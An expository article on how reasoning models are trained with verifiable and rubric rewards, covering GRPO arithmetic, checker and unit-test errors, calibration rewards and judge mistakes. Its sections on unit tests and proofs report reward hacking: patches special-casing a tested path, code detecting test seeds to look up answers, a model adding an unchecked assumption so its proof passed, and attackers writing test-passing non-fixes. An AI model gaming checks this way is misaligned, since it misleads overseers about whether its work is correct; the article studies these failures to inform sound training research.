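# Verifiable outcome rewards and rubric rewards in reasoning-model training, and what formal results on reward hacking say about them

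## How reasoning models are trained on checked answers

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. Developers build one by applying reinforcement learning to a model that has already learned to continue text. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with a known one or running code against tests. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Where no check exists, as with an essay or a research plan, developers may use a rubric reward, a score against written criteria that a second language model usually assigns. Both are text rewards, meaning that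 they depend only on the prompt and the text the model wrote.

### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. They treat it as a probability distribution over the possible responses to a prompt, where a response is everything the model writes, including both its reasoning and its final answer. The verifier is the program (sometimes another model) that reads a response and returns the reward.

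Suppose the prompt is a competition problem whose answer is 204. The policy writes eight responses, which differ because sampling is random. The verifier extracts the final answer from each and returns 1 if it is 204 and 0 otherwise. The optimiser then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the responses with reward 1 more probable and the others less probable, and the loop repeats with new prompts. The policy answers each prompt several times because the update relies on comparing the responses. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe the repeated attempts as measurements of the model's current uncertainty about that prompt.

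*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) showed that a model can be trained this way without seeing worked solutions. The Chinese company DeepSeek took a model called R1-Zero straight from general text training into the training loop. Each of the 10,400 steps scored 512 responses, 16 for each of 32 questions. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest whose answers are numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward gave equal weight to a correct result and to putting the reasoning between the right markers, but it did not score the reasoning itself.

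### From rewards to an update

Most published recipes turn rewards into an update with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant of it. GRPO gives each response an advantage, a number that is positive if the response did better than its group and negative if it did worse:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

r_i is the reward of response i, and the mean and standard deviation are over all responses to the same prompt. If two of eight responses pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each passing response gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The same calculation gives the following values for other splits.

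| Passing, out of 8 | Advantage if passing | Advantage if failing | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

A passing answer therefore gets a much larger advantage on a problem the model nearly always fails than on an easy one. When all eight answers pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

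In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, every token (a word or word fragment) in a response receives the same advantage when the reward comes only at the end. A false step in a response that reaches the right answer is therefore reinforced as much as the correct steps.

Bay and Yearick worked out exactly how large the resulting update is. Setting aside the KL penalty (explained below) and a clipping rule that discourages large moves in a single step, the update for one prompt is

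σ × (s₊ − s₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

when k of G responses pass. The terms s₊ and s₋ are the average directions in which to move the parameters to make the passing and the failing responses more likely. So the direction of the update runs from failures towards passes, and σ, which is just the group's standard deviation, sets its strength. It peaks at an even split. If the policy passes a prompt with probability p, a group is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, which for p = 0.05 and G = 8 comes to about 66%. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of such silent groups at 44% for groups of eight. The verifier's marks on those prompts, right or wrong, change nothing.

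Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual choice before GRPO, trains a second network to predict the expected reward and compares each response's reward with that prediction. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) states that the second network is typically as large as the policy, so removing it roughly halves the memory and computation needed for training. However, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO often needs far more samples per prompt, because it compares each response only with others in its group.

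### The reference model and the KL penalty

The loop as described so far has no brake. If some odd phrasing happened to raise the pass rate, training would push the policy towards it at any cost to the rest of what the model can do. Many recipes therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The charge is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own responses, of

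log( probability under the policy / probability under the reference model )

A response that the policy has made ten times as likely as it was under the reference model adds about 2.3 to that average each time it appears. In *Tülu 3*, a recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained their policy to maximise the verifier's reward minus β times this divergence, so a higher β penalises divergence more. A correct response received a reward of 10 and an incorrect one received 0. When they lowered β, the policy moved further from the reference model and its average score across a broad set of benchmarks usually fell, with one exception among their runs.

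Later recipes loosened the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty measured only how far the policy had moved since the last replacement. These values are not directly comparable with the coefficient in *Tülu 3*, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. *Olmo 3* (December 2025), also from the Allen Institute, removed the penalty altogether. It calls this common practice and reports that it led to neither over-optimisation nor unstable training. This seems at odds with the *Tülu 3* result, but the two projects used different algorithms, models and data, so neither finding refutes the other. A theoretical guarantee that assumes a KL penalty does not cover a run without one.

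### Origin and spread

Lambert and colleagues coined the term RLVR in November 2024. They presented it as a simplification of earlier work that trained models on their own successful solutions or on feedback from running code. Their version used PPO and about 30,000 prompts in mathematics and instruction following. Its gains were modest, with the final 8-billion-parameter model improving from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

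*DeepSeek-R1* made the method popular two months later by combining automatic checks with GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* had paired with a learned reward model, a network trained to predict which responses are good. DeepSeek's researchers dropped that network on reasoning tasks because, in their experience, learned reward models are open to reward hacking in large-scale training. They used learned preference rewards in a later stage of R1's training, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer exposure could lead to hacking.

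Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote at the end of 2025 that RLVR had become the "de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). Willison also quotes him as saying that these runs absorbed computing power once meant for pretraining, the initial stage of learning from general text. Karpathy gives no figures there, and developers of closed models disclose little about their training methods, so the firmer evidence concerns open models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, concludes that RLVR now underpins most open reasoning models.

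Individual reports from 2026 are consistent with this. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with separate instruction-following and reasoning versions, both finished with RLVR. It says that a program can check the answer to every training prompt, so training didn't need a reward model, whose noise might overwhelm the signal. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek used GRPO to train separate expert models for areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, then merged them into one. It describes the rewards for the experts as reward models fitted to each area's success criteria, a broader category than automatic checks. *PaperGym* (2026), which calls RLVR the dominant approach for reasoning, runs GRPO on rubric scores to train a model that writes research plans. All these cases use the same loop with a different source for r_i.

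### Proxy reward, true reward and the verifier's mistakes

GRPO uses a proxy reward, which is the score the verifier returns. The true reward measures what the designer wants to improve, usually correctness. The proxy can be lower or higher than the true reward. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a checker that compares strings and so rejects "0.5" when the stored answer is "1/2". This is a false negative, a correct response that earns no reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, focus on the opposite case, in which code passes every available test but fails on inputs the tests omit. They call such a response an accepted error, though much of the literature calls it a false positive.

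If one of the two passes in the group of eight is a wrong response that the checker accepted, both still get +1.73. The update raises the probability of the wrong response just as it does for the right one, because correctness enters the formula only through the reward r_i. A correct response rejected for its unexpected notation gets −0.58, the same as the responses that are actually wrong. *DeepSeekMath* pointed out in 2024 that current algorithms rely fully on the reward signal, and that even PRM800K, a carefully annotated set of reasoning steps, has wrong labels on roughly a fifth of its items.

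Whether a verifier has made a mistake depends on what the designer wanted. A verifier that accepts a lucky guess after muddled reasoning is right if the aim is only a correct final answer. Gupta and Joshi note that accepting the same response is an error if the aim is valid reasoning, so the same verifier has a higher error rate under that aim.

These mistakes become worse than noise when training leads the policy to produce accepted errors more often. For a verifier that never rejects a correct response, Moya and colleagues write the average reward as the probability of a correct response plus the probability of an accepted error. The training objective depends only on this sum. A policy might be correct 40% of the time and produce accepted errors 10% of the time, for an average reward of 0.50. If after more training it is correct 35% of the time and produces accepted errors 30% of the time,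 the reward rises to 0.65 and the training curve looks healthy, although correctness has dropped by five percentage points. This combination of a rising proxy reward and a falling true reward is reward hacking.

### A room and a string

Much of the theory of reward hacking developed around a different kind of system, such as a cleaning robot whose reward depends on how a room looks to a camera at the end of each day. The robot can increase its reward by cleaning the floor, but also by pushing the dirt under the sofa, turning the camera to the wall, or barring the door so that nobody walks in with muddy shoes. Each of these actions changes the room, and the change lasts into the next day. The robot collects no further reward once someone switches it off, so staying on is valuable under almost any reward the designer might have chosen.

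A model that answers the problem about 204 has no room. It writes a string, the verifier compares a few characters of it with a stored answer, and the episode is over. The next prompt does not depend on what the model wrote. It has no sofa to use and no camera to turn, and the only way for it to collect reward it has not earned is to write a wrong string that the check accepts. What lasts beyond the response is the update to the policy's own parameters. (Models that run commands and edit files while they work fall somewhere between the two pictures.)

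Several formal results could bear on the second case. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues proved a theorem about when one reward function is hackable with respect to another. Everitt and colleagues studied corrupted reward signals in 2017. Other theorems address Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to fail once it becomes a target, and Turner and colleagues proved theorems about power-seeking. Most of these results concern rewards over the states of an environment, in the standard model known as a Markov decision process. The propositions of Moya and colleagues instead start from a verifier and a set of responses. The other results apply only if the conditions of their proofs still hold when the reward depends only on a prompt and a string.

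## Answer checkers and unit tests

Most verifiable outcome rewards come from an answer checker, as in mathematics, or from a test suite, as in programming. Both usually return a single bit, and researchers have measured errors in both.

### How an answer checker works

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes an answer checker as a program that extracts part of the text, normalises it and compares it with the reference answer. In the earlier example, the reference answer is 0.5 and the response ends with 1/2 inside the box the prompt asked for.

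1. Extract: the checker looks for the box and takes out "1/2". If the model forgot the box or wrote two of them, the checker may find nothing, or the wrong string.
2. Normalise: the checker removes spaces and dollar signs and turns typesetting commands into plain text. "1/2" is already plain, so it stays as it is.
3. Compare: "1/2" and "0.5" are different strings, so a checker that only compares strings returns 0.

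More elaborate checkers try several comparisons. One that Xin tested compares the strings, then compares the answers as numbers with a relative tolerance of 0.01%, and finally uses a computer algebra system to check whether the expressions are equal. A checker like this can recognise 1/2 as 0.5, but the tolerance can also make it accept wrong answers. If the reference is 10,000, the answer 10,001 is off by 0.01%, so it passes. Xin found that this checker rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or above. The other three checkers in the audit rejected all the off-by-one answers.

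### How often answer checkers are wrong

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used checkers on real model responses to questions from four mathematics training sets. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference, and two human annotators agreed closely with those verdicts on a sample of 1,000. The checkers' precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, was at least 0.99 everywhere. Their recall, the share of correct answers that they accepted, was lower. The last column shows their results on a set of general science questions.

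| Checker | Math | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Mean of the four | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

On mathematics, these checkers rejected between 7% and 14% of correct answers on average. The rejected answers included 45° where the reference was π/4, and n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 where the reference was the binomial coefficient C(n, 4). They rejected a larger share of correct answers on harder datasets and from stronger models, which Huang and colleagues attribute to difficult questions that only the stronger models solve.

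Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were in fact correct. This figure looks much worse than the previous one but is compatible with it, because it counts correct answers as a share of rejections. Suppose a policy is right on 80% of its attempts, and the checker has a recall of 0.86 and never accepts a wrong answer. Out of 100 responses, it rejects 20 wrong ones and about 11 correct ones, so 36% of its rejections are mistakes. At 50% accuracy, the share would be 12%. So as the policy improves, correct answers make up a growing share of the checker's rejections, even if its recall stays fixed.

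Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers, rather than collecting model responses, in ways that could not change their meaning, so any rejection had to be an error. Acceptance ranged from 53.8% for one checker configuration to 95.2% for another. Two of the four configurations belonged to the same software library, yet they disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. Difficult mathematics rarely caused the failures. Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures of the library's default configuration, which could accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop. Rewrites between fractions and decimals, as in the example of 1/2, failed 25.4% of the time with one checker and 19.1% with another.

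Models produce stray full stops and line breaks less often than Xin's rewrites did, so these percentages do not estimate how many training responses a checker marks incorrectly. They do show that describing a checker only as "rule-based" leaves the reward badly underspecified. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) says that its team examined several checkers by hand before training. It warns that Math-Verify, which the team used extensively, can still fail on unusual formatting and on problems with more than one answer.

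### How unit tests go wrong

For programming tasks there is usually no single correct text to compare with, since many different programs do the same job. The verifier therefore runs the program. Suppose the task is to write a function that reports whether a year is a leap year, and the model writes this:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The test suite calls the leap-year function on 2023, 2024 and 2000 and expects false, true and true. The function passes all three tests, so the reward is 1. But it also returns true for 1900, which was not a leap year, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. A function that returned true for 2000 and 2024 and false for everything else would earn the same reward.

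Adding tests exposes some of these errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, multiplying the number of tests in HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks, by 80 lowered models' measured pass rates by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%. But some programs that fail an added test are correct. On MBPP, a similar set, inspection showed that only about half of the programs that passed the original tests and failed the extended ones were incorrect.

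In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) studied larger tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model has to fix reported bugs in real software projects. Each task comes with a test suite and a reference fix. Rajan gave a language model the bug report, the relevant tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and asked it to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan treated a passing patch as evidence that the task was hackable only if the patch behaved differently from the reference fix on further inputs.

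With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%) accepted such a patch. Gupta and Joshi's survey gives 28.5%, a figure that goes back to an earlier version of Rajan's audit. Rajan has since found that three of the 14 tasks originally flagged passed only when the attacker had submitted the true fix. Correcting this lowered the rate, but a stronger attacker raised it again:

| Attacker | Tasks accepting a patch that differs from the reference | Tasks where it differs on an input the bug report describes |
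|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The second column of percentages is safer to rely on, because a patch that differs from the reference on some other input may be a legitimate alternative. The last row is closest to the situation of a policy in training, which has no access to the reference fix. All of these numbers depend on how hard and how well somebody looked, as well as on the tests. The sample is small and covers only two software projects.

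An attacker's success rate shows what the tests let through. To find out what models do when nobody asks them to cheat, Rajan examined public training sets of model-written patches that had passed their tests. Of 873 patches in one set, 19.4% gave a different result from the reference on an input that the task description mentioned. Most differences were harmless, such as a change in ordering, but a language model that reviewed them judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong fixes. The same procedure gave 5.4% on a second set, and a similar one gave 2.3% on a third. One wrong patch contained a special case for the exact path that the test checked, and another detected the test's random seeds and looked up the answers in a table. No human checked the model's verdicts, and a second model's verdicts on the first set would have given a higher rate.

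### Why the errors lean in opposite directions

An answer checker accepts a response only if it can match the answer to the reference. A wrong numerical answer rarely matches by accident, which explains the precision of 0.99. But a correct answer can be written in many forms, and the checker rejects any form that its rules don't cover.

By contrast, a correct program will pass every unit test if the tests themselves are correct, but so will a wrong program that fails only on untested inputs. Neither three tests nor three thousand can establish what a function does for every year. This is why answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, and unit tests err mostly by accepting wrong programs.

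The proviso about the tests often fails. A test that demands a specific error message the task never mentioned will reject good code. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit in which at least 59.4% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. When Rajan had a language model write extra tests to block the wrong patches, 61.9% of the tests that reached a verdict failed on the reference fix. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker tends to accept wrong solutions or reject correct ones depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is an answer checker or a test suite. That seems right, and it suggests some caution about adding tests automatically, since tests meant to block wrong solutions can reject correct ones at a higher rate.

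Unlike tests, a formal proof covers every input. The model writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel verifies each step. But somebody still has to translate the original problem into a formal statement, and the kernel doesn't check that translation. If the translation mistakenly assumes that n is both greater than 5 and less than 3, any conclusion about n follows and the proof is worthless. *Fyan* (2026) describes a subtler error, a formal statement that left out the finite dimension its source textbook assumed throughout. Human experts approved it because they mentally supplied the missing assumption. An audit of five collections of formal problems, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true or impossible to prove. Software verification has the same weakness. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic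 RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), a model determined that no program could satisfy its specification and added an unchecked assumption to complete the proof. The verifier then reported every obligation as proved. The model received no reward only because a separate audit looked for such assumptions and for changes to the specification.

### What one bit leaves out

Even a verifier that made no mistakes would ignore most differences between responses. Two functions might both identify every leap year correctly, one by applying the calendar rule in a single line and the other by counting up from year 1 in sixty lines, and both would get a reward of 1. A GRPO group of eight correct responses therefore gives the policy no learning signal, even if some are much better written. Failed responses also all get the same reward, whether the solution has one error in the last line or is empty.

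Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call such a set of responses an equivalence class, meaning different behaviours that the evaluator maps to the same score. Because the scores are the same, training can drift towards whichever behaviour is easiest to produce. Researchers have worked most on the case where one model knows an answer and another guesses it.

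### Why a 0/1 reward favours guessing

Suppose the policy has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly. Its expected reward is 0.1 if it answers and 0 if it writes "I don't know", because that doesn't match the reference. Guessing has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being correct is above zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this with an exam that gives no credit for blanks. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. The paper's argument is about the benchmarks developers use to compare models, but the arithmetic is the same when the score is a training reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument directly to RLVR.

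The obvious remedy is to charge for wrong answers. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. A policy with probability p of being right then expects

p − λ(1 − p)

from answering, which is positive only when p > λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 the threshold is 50%, as *TIAR* (2026) also derives, and the 10% guess now has an expected reward of −0.8. With λ = 3 the threshold is 75%. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), a method called TruthRL trains with λ = 1, while another called Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each value of λ.

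What GRPO does with this reward depends on the group. Take eight responses with one correct answer, six wrong answers and one abstention.

| Response | Advantage with rewards 1 / 0 / 0 | Advantage with rewards 1 / −1 / 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (1) | +2.65 | +2.33 |
| Wrong (6) | −0.38 | −0.54 |
| Abstention (1) | −0.38 | +0.90 |

The 0/1 reward discourages the abstention exactly as much as the wrong answers, while the penalised reward reinforces it. But if none of the eight responses abstains, the penalty has no effect, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, and rewards of 1 and −1 then yield the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. A policy that never outputs "I don't know" will therefore not learn to do so from the penalty alone.

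Training can also fail in the opposite direction, with the model learning to abstain on everything. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In a group with seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. *KARL* (2026) reports that such groups dominated what the model learned about abstaining and drove it into an "abstention trap" before it had discovered how to answer correctly. The model stays in the trap because a group in which all eight responses abstain produces no update. Training may therefore not reach the right optimum, even though penalising errors creates it. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) treats this kind of collapse as a caveat to the error-penalised scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend.

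Some researchers adjust the reward for abstaining. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), the developer chooses this reward. In *TIAR*, it depends on the other attempts in the group: it is 1 if all of them failed, 0 if half succeeded, and −1 if all succeeded. The penalty for abstaining is therefore largest on questions that the model can answer.

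### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues leave the model to answer every question but ask it to state a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The second term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. A policy that is right with probability p does best by reporting q = p, which makes its expected reward p − p(1 − p), or p². This grows with p, so the policy also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The 10% guess earns 0.01 on average if the policy labels it honestly, and −0.8 if the policy claims to be certain.

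The logarithmic score also rewards honest probabilities, but it has no lower bound, so a policy can get a higher reward by being wrong on purpose. With that score in place of the Brier term, an answer with an honest 50% chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero gets 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded scoring rule avoids this if the reward for correctness is large enough by comparison. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) includes an extreme version of the failure, in which a scoring rule was the whole reward and correctness earned nothing. Calibration was almost perfect, but accuracy fell to 0.55% with the Brier score and 0.08% with the logarithmic score.

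To test the combined reward, Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the remaining text would often leave the answer uncertain. They measured calibration error, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other datasets |
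|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 0/1 reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| With the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

On mathematics, calibration error was 0.26 with the 0/1 reward and 0.10 with a version of the new reward. On HotpotQA, the 0/1 reward reduced calibration error from 0.53 to 0.37, most likely because the model became more accurate while still assigning full confidence to every answer. A model that does this and is right 63% of the time has an error of exactly 0.37. The model's confidence was also no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. On datasets where its accuracy did not improve, its calibration got worse.

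*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), however, identifies a conflict between the updates that improve accuracy and those that improve calibration, and separates the two. This does not contradict the theorem, which describes the best possible policy but not how training reaches it. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that under GRPO, the model became worse at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones as accuracy rose. The paper's method changes the advantage calculation, and it matched or exceeded GRPO's accuracy on models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reads the confidence directly from the model instead of from text.

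Every scheme that scores confidence against the checker's output sets c to 1 when the checker accepts the answer, whether or not the answer is right. Damani and colleagues used exact string matching for HotpotQA and Math-Verify for mathematics. A perfectly trained policy would therefore report the probability that the checker will accept its answer. If it writes 1/2 where the checker accepts only 0.5, the confidence that scores best is close to zero.

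## Rubrics scored by a language model

Developers use rubric rewards for questions whose responses can't be compared with a known answer or run through a test suite, such as how to treat a patient. Good responses to such a question can differ in wording and emphasis, and one response can be right about the diagnosis but wrong about the dose. A language model, called the judge, decides which of the rubric's criteria a response meets. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics back to educational measurement.

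### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave every prompt its own rubric and computed the reward as

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

where c_j is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets criterion j and 0 if it does not, and w_j is the weight of that criterion. Dividing by the total weight makes long and short rubrics comparable.

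One of their medical prompts is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first, because rapid correction carries risks. The table below shows how two invented responses score on a version of the rubric cut down to three criteria, with the weight of the last one lowered from 2 to 1.

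| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | met | not met |
| Shows the calculation that gives 780 mEq | 3 | not met | met |
| Notes that the patient's blood values indicate severe acidosis | 1 | not met | met |
| Reward | | 5/9 = 0.56 | 4/9 = 0.44 |

Response B recommends giving all 780 mEq at once, more than five times the reference dose. It still scores 0.44, because in a weighted sum the less important criteria can make up for failing the most important one. If the other seven responses in its group meet only the last criterion, GRPO gives B an advantage of +2.65, and training makes the model more likely to recommend the excessive dose.

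The weights are also somewhat arbitrary. For the weighted sums in their experiments, Gunjal and colleagues used 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. With those weights, A and B both score exactly 0.5. They would also both score 0.5 if the last criterion kept its published weight of 2.

Language models wrote most of these rubrics. GPT-4o produced the medical ones and o3-mini the scientific ones, for about 20,000 prompts in each field. Both models received a reference answer and wrote an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt. Some criteria are "pitfalls", which describe common mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues give pitfalls a weight of +0.9 and say they phrase them positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation". But a pitfall in their published bicarbonate rubric begins "Does not mention the risks" and has a weight of −1. With a positive weight, that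 wording would reward a response for leaving out the risks.

### Weighted sums and overall ratings

Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum explicit aggregation. In their alternative, implicit or holistic aggregation, the judge reads the response together with all the criteria and their importance labels and returns a single rating from 1 to 10, which the training program rescales to between 0 and 1. This judge could give response B a very low rating because of its dose alone, but the rating doesn't show how much each criterion counted.

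They also note that the 0/1 reward of RLVR is a rubric with one criterion. The formula reduces to that reward when k = 1, w₁ = 1, and c₁ records whether the answer matches or the tests pass.

With more criteria, the responses in a group are less likely to all tie, which would produce no update. Weights of 5, 3 and 1, for example, allow eight different scores. But small mistakes by the judge can have large effects. Suppose eight responses are equally good and the judge wrongly credits one of them with meeting the criterion of weight 1. After GRPO's rescaling, that response gets +2.65, the same as if it were the only correct response among eight.

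### What rubric training achieved

To test the method, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO, with 16 responses per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They compared several rewards. In Direct-Likert, the judge rates each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric or reference answer, while in Reference-Likert it rates the response against the reference answer. Another reward used a fixed list of generic criteria, which did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

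Holistic aggregation was the best rubric method. Its relative gain over Direct-Likert was up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Its gains over Reference-Likert were small. A further experiment, with 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing, helps separate the rubric's contribution from the reference answer's.

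| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, no reference | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 against a reference | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote with a reference | 35.9% |
| Rubric that humans wrote | 34.8% |

Adding either a reference answer or a rubric to the plain rating improved results by about eight points, and adding both improved them by twelve. A study that compared rubrics only with the plain rating would therefore overestimate the benefit of the rubric format by including some of the reference answer's contribution.

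GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so a policy that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would have looked better than it was. This is less of a problem for the GPQA-Diamond result, because those questions have a known correct option. A later study used the same judge on a closely related model and measured the judge's mistakes.

### How judges err

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared possible training judges with a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). Every judge received the whole rubric at once and returned a short explanation and a yes or no for each criterion. The error rates below are shares of all these decisions, with the panel's majority vote treated as correct.

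| Judge | Medicine: wrongly credited | Medicine: wrongly refused | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

All three judges lean towards accepting, like unit tests and unlike answer checkers. A judge checks for meaning instead of an exact string, so it can accept an unexpected phrasing, but also a statement that is only close to the required meaning.

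A credit is less reliable than these rates suggest. Suppose a response meets 30 of 100 criteria. The medical figures imply that GPT-4o-mini would credit about 33 criteria, about 10 of them (31%) wrongly. For GPT-OSS-120B, 15% of credits would be wrong. Judges do even worse on contested criteria. Gupta and Joshi report that the balanced accuracy of 18 judges ranged from 55.65% to 84.81% on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items, where guessing would give 50%.

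### Wrong credits during training

Mahmoud and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model four times, once for each pairing of a domain (medicine or science) with a judge (GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B). The settings were otherwise identical. The panel took no part in the training but scored checkpoints, copies of the policy saved every 25 steps. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous one and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

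| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, most of what the weaker judge newly rewarded was missing from the policy's responses, according to the panel. In medicine, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters started at about the same rate and also rose by about 25 percentage points, so using a larger policy did not avoid the problem.

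A rising share of wrong credits could mean only that real progress had slowed while the judge kept making mistakes at the same rate. The HealthBench scores are better evidence of harm because a different model, GPT-4.1, graded them. Training with the weaker judge raised the score from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, but further training lowered it to 0.277 by step 450, even though the training reward kept rising. With the stronger judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

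The researchers had a model sort 53,447 wrong credits by cause:

- In 36.0% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion with several parts. The judge's instructions said explicitly that every part had to be met.
- In 34.6%, the judge filled in something the response never stated. For example, it might credit an explanation of why the first dose should be small when the response only gave the dose.
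- In 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportion of each type was almost the same. These proportions also barely changed during training, so the policy did not switch to a new kind of exploit.

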